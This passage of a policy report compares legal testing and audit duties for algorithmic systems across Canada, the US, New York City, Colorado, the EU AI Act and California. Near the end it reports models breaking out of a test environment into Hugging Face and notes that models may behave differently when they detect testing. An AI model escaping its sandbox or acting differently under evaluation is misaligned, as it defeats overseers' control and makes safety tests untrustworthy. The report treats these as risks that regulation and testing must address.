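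Cytori's only safety study of the laboratory version had 12 participants, and the court accepted the FDA's view that this was too few. Probability supports that view, since a study of 12 people has about a 7% chance of missing a problem that occurs in one use out of five. But the judges did not calculate this or suggest how many participants would have been enough, so a developer cannot take a minimum sample size from the ruling.

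FDA Law Blog's *Cytori Case Decision Upholds FDA’s Not Substantially Equivalent Determination* complained that the court "did not do much heavy lifting" and simply deferred to the agency. That description is fair, and such deference is a problem for a company when the FDA's reviewer has made a mistake. But judges would struggle to do better, and closer review might turn every refusal into a contest between paid experts.

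The same approach would protect the FDA if it asked for too little evidence but gave sensible reasons for doing so. A challenge to that kind of decision is also less likely to reach a court. The statute allows "any person adversely affected" by a decision on equivalence to challenge it, and a company that cannot sell its product clearly qualifies. A patient who thinks the FDA cleared a diagnostic program too easily would find it harder to show that the decision harmed them.

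British judges in *Bridges* examined the police's inquiries much more closely, but the police had never made the relevant inquiry, so the judges had no expert judgement to defer to. The FDA, by contrast, had examined Cytori's data and said what was wrong with them. American courts now defer less to agencies on points of law, which might help a developer who disputes what "substantially equivalent" means. A developer whose study was too small would gain little from this change, and recruiting more patients would help it more than suing.

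## Algorithmic impact assessments and bias audits required by law

Outside medicine, governments seldom review studies of software before it goes into use. Several instead require deployers to assess their own systems or hire an auditor, and to publish the result. Canada has required this of federal departments since 2020. The White House has a similar rule for US federal agencies, and New York City has one for private employers. The rules differ considerably in how much a deployer must measure.

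### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers software that federal departments use to make decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that it also covers software that only supports such decisions. Veterans Affairs Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2026), for example, concerns a tool that summarises medical records for staff who decide disability claims. The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board, a cabinet committee that oversees government management, not an Act of Parliament. A department that ignores it faces administrative consequences rather than a fine.

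Before putting a system into use, a Canadian government department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results. The assessment is currently an online questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation (Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*). The risk questions include whether the algorithm is a trade secret, how long the effects of a decision last, and where the data comes from. The mitigation questions cover whom the department consulted, whether it keeps an audit trail, and how it protects privacy. Officials fill in the questionnaire when they start designing the system and again just before launch, and must update it when the system changes.

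The answers to the risk questions add up to a raw impact score of at most 169 points, which the department converts to a percentage of that maximum. A score of up to 25% is level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is level II, up to 75% is level III, and anything higher is level IV (very high impact).

Suppose a department plans to use software to rank benefit applications, and the project's raw score is 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it in level III. The mitigation answers are worth up to 77 points, and a department that earns at least 80% of them, which takes 62 points, may deduct 15% from its raw score. The deduction would lower the score to 76.5, or 45%, and move the project to level II. With 61 mitigation points, the project would stay in level III.

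A single point can therefore change the level, even if it comes from a question that isn't about testing. A department can miss 15 of the 77 points and still get the deduction, so it could probably qualify with good audit trails and privacy safeguards while doing little to test for bias.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat also tells officials who do not know an answer to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, since the department gets no credit for a safeguard it is unsure about, but for risk questions it makes an unexamined system look safer by lowering its score. In *Bridges*, by contrast, not knowing counted against South Wales Police.

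### What the levels require

The table below follows the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the Treasury Board has since amended. The row on peer review gives the current rule.

| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
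| Who may make the final decision | Software | Software | A person | A person |
| Public notice | None | Plain-language notice | Notice, plus how the system works, its training data and the results of any reviews | As level III |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

In the benefits example, the mitigation points would let the department run the software without a person making the final decision and without the department head's approval.

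Before launch, every department must develop "processes" for testing the data and the underlying model for unintended biases, whatever the system's impact level. This wording dates from April 2023. The earlier rules covered the data but not the model, which Treasury Board staff criticised in Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*. The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced the change. The directive does not set a measure of bias, a minimum sample or a maximum acceptable difference, so a department could comply by writing down a sound procedure even if it accepted a poor result.

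The directive deals better with secrecy by requiring departments that buy proprietary software to keep the government's right to test it, and to let outsiders test it, when needed for an audit, investigation or court case. The evidence in *Bridges* showed no such agreement between South Wales Police and NEC.

Peer reviewers come closest to checking a department's claims. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, they should normally have at least five years' relevant experience and disclose any conflict of interest, including payment for the review. They read the department's evidence of bias testing and check whether it answered the questionnaire correctly, but "without necessarily replicating the outputs". They should have access to the model "where possible". The department must publish the review, or a summary, before launching the system.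 A good reviewer could find the flaw in PC Edgell's statistics in *Bridges* from the documents alone, but would have to run the software to find a bias that nobody had measured.

Reviews can also be out of date. In 2022 Canada's immigration department published an assessment of software that sorts visa applications. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* page for the system, its peer review dates from 2018, before the directive existed, and does not cover everything in the directive. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) lists seven systems, including this one, for which the department had published assessments by December 2023.

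### Two published assessments

Canada's employment insurance programme must recalculate about 300,000 claims a year when new information arrives, such as a corrected employment record. Officials trained a model on old claims to predict whether a recalculation would raise a person's benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. They could then close the claims in the last group without working through them. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this model is 20 pages long and contains one test result, which is that the model was 90% accurate in identifying claims that would stay the same.

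That figure may mean very little. In an earlier assessment of a similar model, also called *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, the department estimated a roughly 10% chance that a recalculation would change anything. If so, a program that labelled every claim "no change" would be right about 90% of the time, but out of 300,000 claims it would miss all of the roughly 30,000 people whose benefits should have changed.

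The department may have meant something stronger, such as that the model recognises 90% of the unchanged claims while also finding most of the others. A reader cannot tell, because there is no figure for how many underpaid people the model missed. The earlier assessment estimated that these people would lose a median of $300 and an average of $900 each. Department staff also check a random sample of the claims that the model would close, which is a good way to find the error rate, but the assessment does not include any results.

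It also does not compare the model's accuracy for different groups. The department earned two points for saying it had a documented process for testing its data for bias, but said the process was not public. It had not done the analysis of effects by sex and other characteristics that the directive requires from level II upwards.

The later model was in level I, so it needed neither that analysis nor a peer review. Its raw score was 30. The maximum was 126 in an earlier edition of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which seems to be the edition that applied, so the score was 24%. The earlier model had been in level II. One reason for the difference is that officials said then, but not for the later model, that the project was in an area of intense public scrutiny or frequent litigation, which added three points. With those points, the later model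 would have scored 33, or 26%, and the department would have had to find an outside reviewer.

Both answers may have been sincere, since the first project dealt with an old backlog and people can disagree about what counts as "intense" scrutiny. But the people who decided had an interest in the answer, and nobody outside the department had to check it.

Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* for a prototype assistant shows how promises count as mitigation. The assistant advises staff who are clearing a backlog of problems with public servants' pay. It had a raw score of 54 and a mitigation score of 38. If the maximum mitigation score was 46, as in the earlier edition of the tool, the department needed 37 points for the 15% deduction. It got the deduction, and its score fell to 46. (It would have been in level II anyway.)

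The project was still at the design stage, so many of the 38 points were for things the department said it would do. Two were for a future process to test data for bias, and without them the department would not have qualified for the deduction. It gained another point by saying that information would stay in a closed system with no connection to any other, although it said elsewhere in the assessment that the assistant would connect to other systems. The department reported only one result, that staff spent 22% less time on each case of the type they had tried. It did not report how often the assistant's advice was right.

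The questions have since improved. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025) added a question about whether the department has assessed performance for people who differ in race, sex, age, disability and other respects. If it found differences, it must describe them and answer yes or no on whether they are justified. It must also describe the metrics it used to address bias in the model. A department can still answer that it has not assessed performance if it explains why. That answer would at least put the gap on the public record, where a journalist or a claimant's lawyer could find it.

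### The rule for American federal agencies

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. Much of the memorandum encourages agencies to adopt AI faster, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. It defines this as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety, as quoted in Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. AI that affects patients' diagnosis or treatment is presumed to be high-impact, according to Winston & Strawn's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*.

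This is narrower than the Canadian rule. The Canadian tool that summarises veterans' records falls under the directive because it supports decisions, even though staff review every file. An American agency with the same tool could argue that the summary is not a principal basis for any decision.

An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, and the tests must simulate the real-world outcomes the agency expects. If the agency cannot see the source code, model or data, it must test the software another way, such as by sending it queries and recording the answers, or by giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. This addresses the problem in *Bridges*, where the judges wrote as if a tester needed NEC's training images.

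The agency must also complete an impact assessment. FairNow, which sells AI compliance software, says it covers the system's purpose, data quality, costs and potential impacts, along with a schedule for reassessment and an independent review. An American agency therefore needs an independent review of every high-impact system, whereas a Canadian department can avoid peer review if its system scores low. Neither the memorandum nor the directive sets a pass mark.

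The White House's updated AI guidance for federal agencies replaced a 2024 memorandum that had separate categories for AI affecting rights and AI affecting safety, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. Under the 2024 memorandum, agencies had to look for disparities between demographic groups when AI affected people's rights. The new guidance has no separate requirement of that kind, though an assessment of potential impacts should still cover civil rights. An agency could now competently test a system's overall accuracy without breaking the results down by race.

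Each agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the practices for a particular system, but must explain in writing why following the practice would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical work. Agencies must report waivers to OMB and make them public, according to *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. They had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document that they were following the practices, and must safely stop using AI that does not comply.

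Agencies list their uses of AI in annual inventories. They published the 2025 inventories around the end of January 2026, before the deadline, so the inventories cannot show which agencies met it. The inventories also give more information about whether an agency did a test than about what it found. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration officers use on people they stop, as high-impact and already deployed. Wired reported that the developer was NEC, whose software South Wales Police used, and that Immigration and Customs Enforcement still planned to identify the app's potential impacts in an assessment.

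Officers had been using the app since the previous year, so the assessment's findings would come too late for the people they had already scanned, though the agency could argue that it had until April. Under *Bridges*, a British police force that used the app before assessing it would probably have breached the PSED. An OMB memorandum does not normally give members of the public a right to sue, so the main check on a late assessment is OMB.

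### New York City's impact ratio

New York City did choose a measure in its Local Law 144, which it began to enforce in July 2023. The law covers software that scores or classifies people for hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor check the software for bias every year, post a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

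The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group with the highest rate. In an invented example, the tool selects 40% of men and 25% of women.

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 400 | 160 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 100 | 25% | 0.625 |

The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex, such as Hispanic women. The calculation is the same as in the four-fifths rule in federal employment law, under which a ratio of 0.625 would generally be evidence of adverse impact. But the city set no minimum, so an employer with that ratio can post it and keep using the tool. Rejected applicants could still use the figure in a discrimination claim.

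A fixed measure prevents auditors from choosing the most flattering definition of fairness, lets job applicants understand the result, and allows researchers to compare employers. The Canadian assessments have none of these advantages, because one department reports accuracy and another reports time saved.

The impact ratio's main weakness is that it does not take into account how well anyone would do the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 40 in each group would be good employees. The tool selects the 40 good men, but it cannot tell the women apart, so it selects 40 of them at random, of whom about 16 would be good. Both selection rates are 40% and the impact ratio is a perfect 1, yet the tool has rejected about 24 good women and no good men. Software that picked applicants from both groups at random would also have a ratio close to 1. Local Law 144 does not require employers to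 check whether their tools predict job performance, which Albemarle's paper mill at least tried to do in its badly flawed validation study.

Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, which may be far from the employer's actual cut-off. If men's and women's scores follow bell curves of the same width, with the women's average a quarter of a standard deviation lower, the impact ratio at the median is 0.82. The employer could lawfully post that figure even if it interviewed only the top 5% of applicants and so selected women at 0.60 times the rate of men.

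Several employers that use the same tool may also rely on one audit of their combined data. If one employer selects 40% of men and 20% of women, and another of the same size selects 20% of men and 40% of women, each has a ratio of 0.5, but together they select 30% of both sexes, for a ratio of 1. An employer with few applicants may have no better option than pooled data, though its candidates learn little from the audit about how the tool treats people at that company. The audits do not have to cover age or disability, so they would not have helped much with Derek Mobley's claims that Workday's tools discriminated on those grounds.

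### How many employers complied

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found bias audits from 18 employers (under 5%) and notices about the use of a tool from 13.

The other employers may not have broken the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that theirs was not covered. The city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer can say that its recruiters treat a score as one consideration among many, and an outsider cannot easily show otherwise. Wright and colleagues called this "null compliance", meaning that an absent audit could be either a breach or a lawful choice.

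The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, the city agency that enforces the law, did little to find out which. The New York State Comptroller audited the agency's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The agency had surveyed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) notes that the auditors called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints.

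The agency received only two complaints in the two years. When the auditors called the city's helpline to make test complaints, three quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. People also seldom know that they have something to complain about, because an applicant who has seen no notice has no reason to suspect the software. According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the agency had the most trouble identifying breaches when employers did not disclose that they used AI or post an audit.

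Employers also have a financial reason not to publish poor audit results. The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one, although each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that posts a poor ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discrimination, and a lawsuit could cost far more than the penalty. Auditors have told researchers that some employers paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to improve. More inspections would help, but inspectors would also need to look inside companies, because a website does not show which tools an employer uses or how much weight its recruiters give them.

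### Colorado drops the impact assessment

Colorado had planned to go much further than New York City. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, would have covered software that plays a substantial part in decisions about jobs, housing, loans, health care and similar matters. Deployers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run a risk management programme and complete an impact assessment every year. Businesses objected to the cost, and legislators postponed the start from February to June 2026.

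In May 2026, before any of these duties took effect, Colorado replaced the Act with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Deployers will have to tell people when they use automated technology in such a decision. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the technology's role and offer that person a way to correct wrong data and have a human reconsider the decision. The new law leaves out the annual impact assessment and the general duty of care, so it will not require deployers to test anything.

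A person who knows that software rejected her, and why, is better placed to complain than most applicants in New York, and a company can comply with the new law at modest cost. But, as with the Houston teachers' scores, she cannot tell from her own record that a model rejects good borrowers from her neighbourhood twice as often as good borrowers from elsewhere. Only a test on many people would reveal that, and the new law lets the deployer or developer decide whether to run one. The ordinary bans on discrimination still apply, so a careful company will test anyway.

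### Whether assessments change decisions

The World Privacy Forum, a research group, points out in *AI Governance on the Ground* that Canada's tool relies on self-assessment, as do several others around the world. The published results show why this is a concern. Officials who want to launch a system rate its risk themselves, score points for having a process, and do not have to report the results on the questionnaire. They may still have full test results on file.

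Evidence that assessments change decisions is thin, and the best of it concerns privacy. Since 2002 American agencies have had to write privacy impact assessments before adopting many kinds of new technology. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan (2008), in *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies*, compared two programmes that used radio chips to identify travellers. The State Department wrote a cursory assessment of its plan to put chips in passports, while the Department of Homeland Security wrote a much more serious one for its trial of chips in visitors' entry forms. Both departments had the same legal duty, but Homeland Security had a privacy officer with her own staff, expertise and some independence. That plausibly explains the difference, although two programmes cannot prove a general rule. It suggests that an agency needs people who can do the assessment and are senior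 enough to delay a launch.

In Britain, Essex Police wrote an equality impact assessment and went ahead with its cameras, pausing them only around the time that researchers measured a racial disparity. The assessment's one use was that it committed the force in writing to considering bias.

This is a reason to include testing in assessments rather than abandon them. A Canadian department could report, for each group, how many people it tested, the system's false positive and false negative rates, and the setting used. For the employment insurance model, a half-page table of predicted against actual outcomes would show whether the 90% figure was meaningful. The EU's AI Act will require some deployers to assess effects on fundamental rights, and their assessments could have the same weakness if they contain no test results.

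Courts have given departments little reason to do more. In *Bridges* the judges faulted the police's data protection assessment for a legal mistake about privacy, not for its lack of test results. No Canadian court appears to have ruled on whether a department's algorithmic impact assessment was good enough. The closest cases concern Chinook, a tool that arranges immigration applicants' details for officers to review. In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man who had been refused a work permit complained about the use of AI. Justice Henry Brown of the Federal Court replied that he had to decide whether the refusal was reasonable, whether or not AI had contributed to it. An officer had made the decision, and there was no evidence that the tool was unreliable.

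A better-prepared claimant might rely, as Jeffrey Ewert did, on a statutory duty to keep information accurate. The duty in his case bound only the prison service, but Canada's Privacy Act imposes almost the same duty on every federal institution that uses personal information to make decisions about people. If a judge applied the Supreme Court's reasoning in Ewert's case to the Privacy Act, and a department had admitted in a published assessment that it had not compared its system's performance across groups, that admission would be useful evidence against the department.

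## Testing duties under the EU AI Act and frontier model laws

The European Union's AI Act goes further than the Canadian and American rules on impact assessments, because it makes some developers set a pass mark before they test. The Act became law in 2024 and takes effect in stages. It classes some software as "high-risk", including most tools that screen job applicants, score borrowers or recognise faces in a crowd. The developer, whom the Act calls the "provider", must test such a system before selling it. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots.

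The EU has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2026, but it has postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them but left the main article on testing unchanged.

### A pass mark set before the test

The European Commission's *Article 9* requires developers to test a high-risk system before it goes on sale or into use, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its intended purpose. The metric is what the developer measures, and the threshold is the level the system must reach, similar to a performance goal in a medical device trial.

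Suppose a company sells software that rejects unqualified job applicants, and sets a limit of 10% on the share of qualified people it wrongly rejects in each ethnic group. In a test on 200 qualified people from one group, the software rejects 14, or 7%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 11%, so the company cannot be confident that the true rate is below 10%.

The Act does not clearly require this calculation. It leaves "probabilistic thresholds" undefined, and a developer could argue that it is enough for 7% to be less than 10%. The company could also have set its limit at 20%. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk be "judged to be acceptable" but does not specify who judges it, and in practice the developer will do so first. Similarly, the Court of Appeal did not define "unacceptable bias" in *Bridges*.

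Setting the threshold in advance is still useful, because a developer who has seen the results can pick the measure that makes the system look best. A developer can also keep testing until the system passes. If a test wrongly passes an inadequate system one time in 20, the system has about a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tests. Annex IV of the Act requires the developer's technical file to contain all test reports, dated and signed, and the developer must keep the file for ten years. A regulator who asks for the file should therefore be able to see the failed attempts, but the public has no right to see it.

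### Data, accuracy and groups

Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) is a law firm's copy of the Act with the July changes marked. Under Article 10, a developer's training and testing data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. The developer must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take account of the place and setting where people will use the system. If these rules applied to a risk tool bought by a Canadian prison service, the service could expect the developer to have considered Indigenous prisoners, which nobody had done properly for the tools in *Ewert*.

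EU law restricts the use of data about race or health, which makes it harder to test for racial bias. A new Article 4a lets developers of high-risk systems use such data when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias and anonymised or synthetic data would not be adequate. The July amendment gave deployers, and developers of other AI, a similar permission, but expressly does not oblige them to use it. A welfare department that does not know its claimants' ethnicity could therefore collect some of this data for a test, or continue without it.

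Whoever uses Article 4a must delete the data once the bias has been corrected or the permitted storage period ends, whichever comes first. This protects people's privacy but makes it harder to run the same test on the next version. The National Physical Laboratory reused its volunteers' faces to compare four companies' software. A European laboratory that wanted to reuse faces in this way would probably do better to ask its volunteers for consent than to rely on Article 4a.

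Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure for any use. The developer has to declare the level in the instructions, which under Article 13 must also cover performance for particular groups "when appropriate". For facial recognition, this seems appropriate in almost every case, but the wording lets a reluctant developer argue otherwise.

The Act also requires facial recognition systems to keep logs that include the images that led to a match, but the logs need not include the faces that matched nobody. A police force could comply fully and still be unable to work out its false positive rate for each ethnic group, as PC Edgell was in *Bridges*. Bias therefore has to be measured in the test before sale.

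### What deployers have to do

Public bodies, and private companies that provide public services, must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it. Banks that use AI to score borrowers and insurers that use it to price life or health cover must do the same. This duty does not cover ordinary private employers that use AI to choose staff, or anyone using AI in critical infrastructure.

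Under Article 27, the deployer must describe how and how often it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what could go wrong for them, how staff will oversee the system and what it will do if the harm occurs. It does not have to test anything. It relies on what the developer has told it about the risks, and sends the regulator a completed questionnaire. The July amendment lets deployers refer to their data protection assessment instead of repeating it, and requires the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees AI, to supply a template. This will save work, but the Canadian assessments show that a completed questionnaire may reveal little about whether software works.

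The public sector equality duty (PSED) makes the deployer responsible for checking the software. Under the AI Act, the developer does most of the testing. This makes sense because the developer knows the software best and can test it once for all its customers, but its figures may not apply to every customer. Corsight's software did much better on footage from other police forces' cameras than with Essex Police's own equipment, so a developer could honestly declare a figure to a force whose own results would be worse.

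The Act deals with this mainly after launch. Deployers must monitor the system and suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. They must also make sure that the input data is relevant and representative, as far as they control it. Monitoring can reveal a false alert that leads to a complaint, but it will seldom reveal that the camera missed a wanted person or that the software rejected a good applicant.

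A deployer can also legally become the developer. If an employer uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, it changes the system's intended purpose to a high-risk one, and Article 25 makes the employer responsible for the testing. The original developer must then help, for example by disclosing known failures and giving access for testing. It does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough, and the employer would then have to test the system without a right to the original developer's help.

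### When a developer may assess itself

Before sale, the developer must complete a conformity assessment. Whether anyone else takes part depends on the type of system and on whether the developer has applied the EU's "harmonised standards". These technical documents set out how to meet the law's requirements, and a system that follows them is presumed to comply.

| System | Developer applied the standards in full | Standards are missing or only partly applied |
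|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition and other biometrics | Developer chooses self-assessment or an outside body | Outside body |
| Hiring, education, benefits, credit and most other listed uses | Developer alone | Developer alone |
| Regulated products, such as medical devices | As the product's own law requires | The same, but any right to self-assess that depends on standards is lost |

The outside body is normally a notified body, as for medical devices, but it is a public regulator for biometric systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use. The outside body examines the developer's quality management and technical file, and can run its own tests if it is not satisfied with the developer's. If the Commission has published "common specifications" to fill a gap in the standards, a developer can apply those instead.

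The second row covers many of the systems that have ended up in court elsewhere. A company like Workday could choose its own metric and threshold, decide that its hiring software had passed, and sell it in Europe without anyone outside the company taking part in the assessment. National regulators can demand the file later, which gives a developer that expects this some reason to be careful.

Adding high-risk AI to a product does not automatically require assessment by an outside body. The amendment confirms that manufacturers keep whatever choice of assessment procedure the product's own law gives them.

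After a substantial modification, the developer must carry out a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes the developer planned and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial. This rule resembles the FDA's change control plans and raises the same worry that the developer judges the results of its own retest.

### Late standards and new dates

The Commission originally asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write the standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline. When legislators postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026, they gave the continuing delay to the standards as a main reason, along with the slow appointment of national regulators. Member states were due to tell the Commission their contact point for enforcement by August 2025. Only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*,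 in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed tying the start date to when the standards were ready, but legislators preferred fixed dates, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Developers can therefore plan ahead, and late standards will not automatically postpone the rules. But if the standards are late again, developers will have to test without them. Makers of facial recognition software would then need an outside body to assess it, while makers of hiring software would only have less guidance.

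The standards may contain few numbers when published. One accuracy standard must cover exam marking, credit scoring and border checks, and no single error rate would suit all three, so it will more likely explain how to choose and justify a threshold. That would still help, especially if it required developers to report confidence intervals and results for each group.

Systems already on sale when the rules start can stay on sale without meeting them, as long as the developer does not significantly change the design. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore be sold to private employers for years without the tests. The exemption also gives developers a reason not to improve old products.

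### Evaluating general-purpose models

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer must evaluate the model with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model do something dangerous. The developer must also document the results, reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

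This duty requires developers to test their models but doesn't set a result the models must achieve. The details are in the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Developers can sign the Code and use it to show that they comply, or they can show compliance in another way. According to the amendment, the Code has "limited legal effect" and, unlike a harmonised standard, creates no presumption that a developer who follows it has met the law. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

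The Code requires a full risk assessment before release and lighter evaluations during development, at points the developer sets beforehand, such as after a certain amount of training. A developer that tests only at the end may find a dangerous ability after months of work, when customers are already waiting. The developer must report to the AI Office by the time of release, or within 15 business days afterwards in some cases. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months.

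Evaluations must meet standards of rigor that would have improved several of the studies in court cases. The results must be accurate for the test conditions and not caused by faulty methods, they must carry over to real conditions, and others must be able to reproduce them. Testers must also try to bring out everything the model can do, using the effort and tools that a person misusing it might have, because a model that fails a task when asked once may succeed with a better prompt, a search engine and a hundred attempts.

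A signatory must test the model and also bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as one already assessed or the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The first exception is sensible but depends on the developer's own comparison. The second could matter a good deal, since few organisations can test whether a model would help someone with biological weapons.

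The developer also decides how much risk is acceptable. It defines risk levels in advance, mostly by what the model can do, and may release the model only if the risk is acceptable by its own criteria. But the Code tries to ensure that the people who want to release a model aren't the only ones who judge it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four responsibilities that a developer must assign: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

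### The AI Office's first months of enforcement

Developers have had these duties since August 2025, but the Commission could not punish breaches for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and access to a model, and order changes. The risks covered include loss of human control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation (Xinhua, 2026, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*).

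The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing. It does not appear to have fined anyone or published its own evaluation by early December, so nobody yet knows what it would consider an inadequate test.

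An incident in July showed how much the EU depends on developers for information. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and California has since sued OpenAI over it. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, as 高 reported. He wanted the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The models did the damage while they were still being tested, so a rule that only requires testing before release would not prevent such an incident. Lighter evaluations during development might prevent one if developers take them seriously.

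### Why a general model is harder to test than a device

The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" has a fairly clear meaning for a device like IDx-DR, the software that looks for diabetic eye disease, because everyone agrees on what it is for. A general-purpose model may write a wedding speech, check a contract and help with a chemistry experiment, so its developer cannot name one purpose, and no single error rate would cover all its uses.

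Article 55 avoids this problem by basing testing on dangers instead of purposes. But dangers are hard to measure directly. Testers cannot run a trial in which a model helps some people and not others to build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory methods or harmless tasks that need similar skills. They then have to argue that the substitute predicts the danger, the kind of validation that Albemarle's paper mill failed to provide for a much simpler test.

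Failures may also be too rare to find by sampling. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million conversations a day and gives dangerous help in one out of every ten million, or ten times a day. By the 3/*n* rule, a tester would need about 30 million conversations without a failure to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in ten million.

An average failure rate is less informative when people are trying to cause the failure, which patients at an eye clinic are not. If each attempt to get past a model's safeguards has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, a person who tries 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Adversarial testers try to imitate such attackers, but if they find no way past the safeguards in three weeks, they have not shown that none exists.

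A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested, and the Code directs evaluators to guard against this. The police software in *Bridges* could not detect testing. The same model can become more capable after the test, when a customer connects it to new tools or lets it work for longer. A test that finds a dangerous ability is still strong evidence, but a clean result is weaker evidence of safety than it would be for a medical device, and a regulator should not treat the two alike.

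### California and New York

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, mostly requires large developers to publish a testing policy, called a framework, and follow it. It applies in full to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The framework must explain how the company decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and how it uses outside evaluators. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Before releasing a new model, the company must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

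The law does not specify which tests to run, how many, or what result should stop a release. A company complies if it carries out the tests it promised, even if they are weak. If it skips a promised test, it breaks the law, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. This gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. But the framework is public, so researchers and journalists can compare companies. The ban on false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk also gives the published results some legal weight.

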